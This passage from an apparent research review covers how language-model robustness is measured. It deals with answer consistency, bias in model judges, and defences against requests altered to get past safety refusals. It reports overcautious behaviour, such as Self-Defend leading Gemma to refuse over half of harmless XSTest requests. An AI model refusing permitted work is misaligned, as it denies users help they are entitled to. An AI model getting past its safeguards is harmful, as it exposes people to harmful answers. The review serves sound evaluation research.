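Accuracy explained 92.4 percent of the variation in robustness across combinations of model and dataset. On film reviews, the models were 95 to 97 percent accurate and gave the same answer in all 24 configurations for 81 to 94 percent of the reviews. If a model with 95.5 percent accuracy made its errors at random, it would be right in all 24 configurations for only 33 percent of reviews (0.955²⁴), so the errors must have been concentrated on a few difficult reviews.

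However, much of the 92.4 percent comes from comparing easy datasets with hard ones. Someone evaluating an intervention compares two versions of a model on the same task, where the link between accuracy and robustness can be much weaker. On a set of yes-or-no questions, two sizes of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss differed by one point in accuracy, but the larger was robust on 78 percent of the questions and the smaller on 56 percent. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, a six-point gap in accuracy came with a 40-point gap in robustness.

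Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that researchers may need to put less effort into measuring robustness, because it will improve along with performance. That is reasonable advice for deciding which tasks are ready for practical use, but less helpful for choosing between two models that perform a task equally well. They also did not test commercial models or hostile inputs, so their experiment does not show that resistance to attacks improves with performance.

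A model can be highly accurate and still noticeably inconsistent. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 percent on a stricter measure. As Rojas (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, this measure requires correct answers to all four variants in repeated attempts.

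Some fall is inevitable because each additional answer gives a model another chance to fail. With two attempts at each of four variants, a model that is right 97 percent of the time would get all eight answers right only 78 percent of the time if its errors were independent (0.97⁸). The actual average is higher, which suggests that failures cluster in certain families, as they did among the film reviews. The five models' scores on the stricter measure, 80.5 to 92.4 percent, are close to the robustness that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found at similar accuracy. The two studies' results differ less than their standards for acceptable inconsistency.

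Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four attempts, and they chose questions on which a failure would seem absurd. The 85.8 percent therefore does not estimate reliability on everyday questions in general. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73 percent of the wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these mistakes than with questions about text and symbols, so a text-only test would overestimate the benefit of longer reasoning.

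### Counting only the changes that repetition does not explain

If a model changes its answer after someone rewords a question, it might also have changed its answer to an exact repeat. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, separated these effects in a study of models that judge which of two answers is better. They sent each original prompt twice, and then sent versions with a cue that should not matter, such as a claim that most people prefer the worse answer. Their measure is the excess:

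excess = share of verdicts that change with the cue − share that change on repetition

Suppose two judges each compare 100 pairs of answers.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that change on repetition | 9 | 0 |
| Verdicts that change with the cue | 12 | 10 |
| Verdicts that stay the same with the cue | 88 | 90 |
| Excess | 3 | 10 |

The cue affected judge B more than judge A, because A would have changed about nine verdicts without it. An evaluator who counts only the verdicts that stayed the same under the cue would miss this and rate B as slightly more robust. A is still less reliable overall, because its verdicts change without any reason, so an evaluator should report the repetition rate as well as the excess.

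The excess can understate the effect of a cue, because random changes sometimes undo changes that the cue caused. If a cue reverses a share f of the verdicts and chance independently reverses a share r, the observed share of changes is f + r − 2fr, and subtracting r leaves an excess of f(1 − 2r). With both shares at 10 percent, the excess is 8 percent instead of 10. Lukassen and colleagues consider this error small for most of their judges. They call a judge biased only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its excess is above 5 verdicts in 100.

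This correction changed their main comparison. They tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text, and seven language models, five of them from 2026. The typical decision model looked more robust than the typical 2026 language model in eight of 11 tests when measured by the share of verdicts that stayed the same under the cue, but it was more robust in only three when measured by the excess. Decision models rarely change a verdict on repetition, so the first measure made them look less sensitive to cues than they were.

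It also matters which answer contains the cue. When Lukassen and colleagues added an invented citation to the worse answer, the typical decision model's accuracy rose from 66 to 81 percent, but it fell to 41 percent when they added one to the better answer. The models apparently favoured answers without these citations, so a test that added them only to worse answers would have recorded the bias as an improvement.

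Two of the decision models were fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.8-27B, which the team also tested as an ordinary judge. When the cue was a claimed majority, the original model had an excess of 6 in 100, while the fine-tuned models had 26 and 27. Fine-tuning may have caused the difference, but the original also wrote a short explanation before each verdict, which may have made it less susceptible to the cue.

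A decision model may favour whichever answer comes first. One intervention, asking in both orders and averaging the probabilities, cancels this preference by design. It doubled the number of queries and changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points.

### Safeguards and wrongful refusals

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and many add defences against users who try to get around the refusals. A model that refused everything would never give a harmful answer, so evaluators also need to measure how often it refuses harmless requests and how well it does ordinary tasks. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes two tests of wrongful refusal, XSTest and OR-Bench, which consist partly or wholly of harmless requests that sound alarming. A question about how to kill a frozen computer program would be an example.

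Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, compared 11 defences on six openly available models. They measured resistance to harmful requests, wrongful refusals, task accuracy and the computing power required. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered with no defence and with three of the defences.

| Defence | DeepSeek | Gemma | Llama | Mistral | Phi | Qwen |
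|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1 | 11.1 | 7.5 | 28.0 | 31.5 | 15.0 |
| Self-Defend (the model examines the request before answering) | 8.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| PriorityGoal (an instruction to put safety first) | 7.5 | 11.5 | 25.6 | 10.6 | 7.5 | 18.6 |
| Self-Paraphrase (the model rewords the request first) | 24.1 | 21.0 | 31.5 | 31.2 | 30.2 | 19.1 |

PriorityGoal helped three models considerably but more than tripled the share of harmful requests that Llama answered. A developer therefore cannot assume that a defence will work on a new model. The test used plainly worded harmful requests, so it didn't measure how well each defence resists disguised ones.

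Self-Defend was best at preventing harmful answers, but it lowered task accuracy substantially. With this defence, Gemma answered none of the harmful requests but refused more than half of the harmless ones in XSTest. Self-Paraphrase caused few wrongful refusals, but five of the six models let through more harmful requests with it than with no defence. A simple filter that rejects requests with statistically unusual wording largely preserved accuracy on difficult tasks but often refused ordinary questions from real users. A team could make any of the three look best by choosing which single measure to report.

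The acceptable rate of wrongful refusal depends partly on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose a defence reduces the share of harmful requests answered from 15 to 1 percent but raises the share of harmless requests refused from 5 to 40 percent. If 100 of every 10,000 requests are harmful, the defence prevents 14 harmful answers and causes 3,465 additional wrongful refusals, or about 250 for each harmful answer prevented. The ratio would usually be lower than one calculated from XSTest results, because the harmless requests in XSTest sound more alarming than most. Zhang and colleagues found more wrongful refusals on XSTest than on ordinary user questions.

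In adversarial training for language models, developers train a model to refuse harmful requests altered to get past its safeguards. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) points out that a model can learn to begin with a standard refusal without learning to stop a harmful answer it has already begun. A test that checks only how answers begin would miss this weakness.

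Their method uses two copies of the same model. The teacher is given the original harmful request, which it refuses, and the student is given the altered one. Training moves the student's choice of each next word towards the teacher's as the student writes its answer. The student also trains on harmless requests, to keep its ordinary behaviour from changing.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues separately measured resistance to attacks, variety of answers, general capability and refusal of harmless requests. On two base models, attacks succeeded less often against the intervention they tested than against a leading earlier method, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell only slightly. Refusal of harmless requests remained a problem, which they would have missed by measuring only attack success and accuracy.

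Other training methods also involve compromises. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to teach refusal to the same three open models. No method achieved all three of their aims: refusals that did not depend on a few fragile components inside the model, no loss of general capability, and safety behaviour that developers could correct with small edits.

Adding harmless examples to the training data can reduce wrongful refusals, but the effect depends on the examples chosen. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), adding harmless requests with dangerous-sounding wording reduced both wrongful refusals and unsafe answers, compared with training on refusals alone. Also adding general helpful answers reduced refusals further but made unsafe answers more common again. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. When the harmless examples had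 less in common with the harmful training data, the model refused more often and attacks succeeded less often. A likely reason is that the model learns to refuse certain words instead of harmful intentions, which blocks some attacks but also blocks harmless requests.

Even the number of refusals depends on who or what counts them. Most teams use another language model to decide whether an answer is a refusal, and *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared such automatic judges with people. One judge was right on 98.3 percent of 120 examples in a safety test, but on answers to harmless requests its agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.48. WildGuard, a widely used classifier, reached 0.60, and a judge with instructions written for this purpose reached 0.81. An intervention may therefore appear to reduce wrongful refusals according to one judge but not another.

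### Few comparisons with people

Researchers rarely compare language models' error patterns with people's, whereas image researchers do so using error consistency. Researchers testing safeguards usually assume that a model should refuse every harmful request and answer every harmless one. They do not check whether people would hesitate over the same borderline requests. One of Kelly and colleagues' research questions, however, is how models' errors relate to what people find difficult.

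Human answers would also help interpret some existing results. Lukassen and colleagues found that rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone reduced the typical decision model's accuracy from 99 to 42 percent. The models may be biased against emotional language, or the rewriting may have made the answers less clear. Lukassen and colleagues note that only human judgments of the same answers could settle this.

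The *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares models with people because it tests whether models can stand in for survey respondents. When a question was reworded without changing its meaning, people gave the same answer about 85 percent of the time. One model did so about 90 percent of the time, and the other eight always did. Perfect consistency would be an advantage on a factual question, but here it makes the models less like the people they are supposed to imitate.

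People were also sensitive to option order. Reversing the options in a question about attention to politics lowered the share of people choosing one answer by 4.4 percentage points. The same change had almost no effect on three of the models, but lowered a Mistral model's share by 10.6 points. These figures compare overall rates, so they do not show whether models and people change their answers to the same questions.
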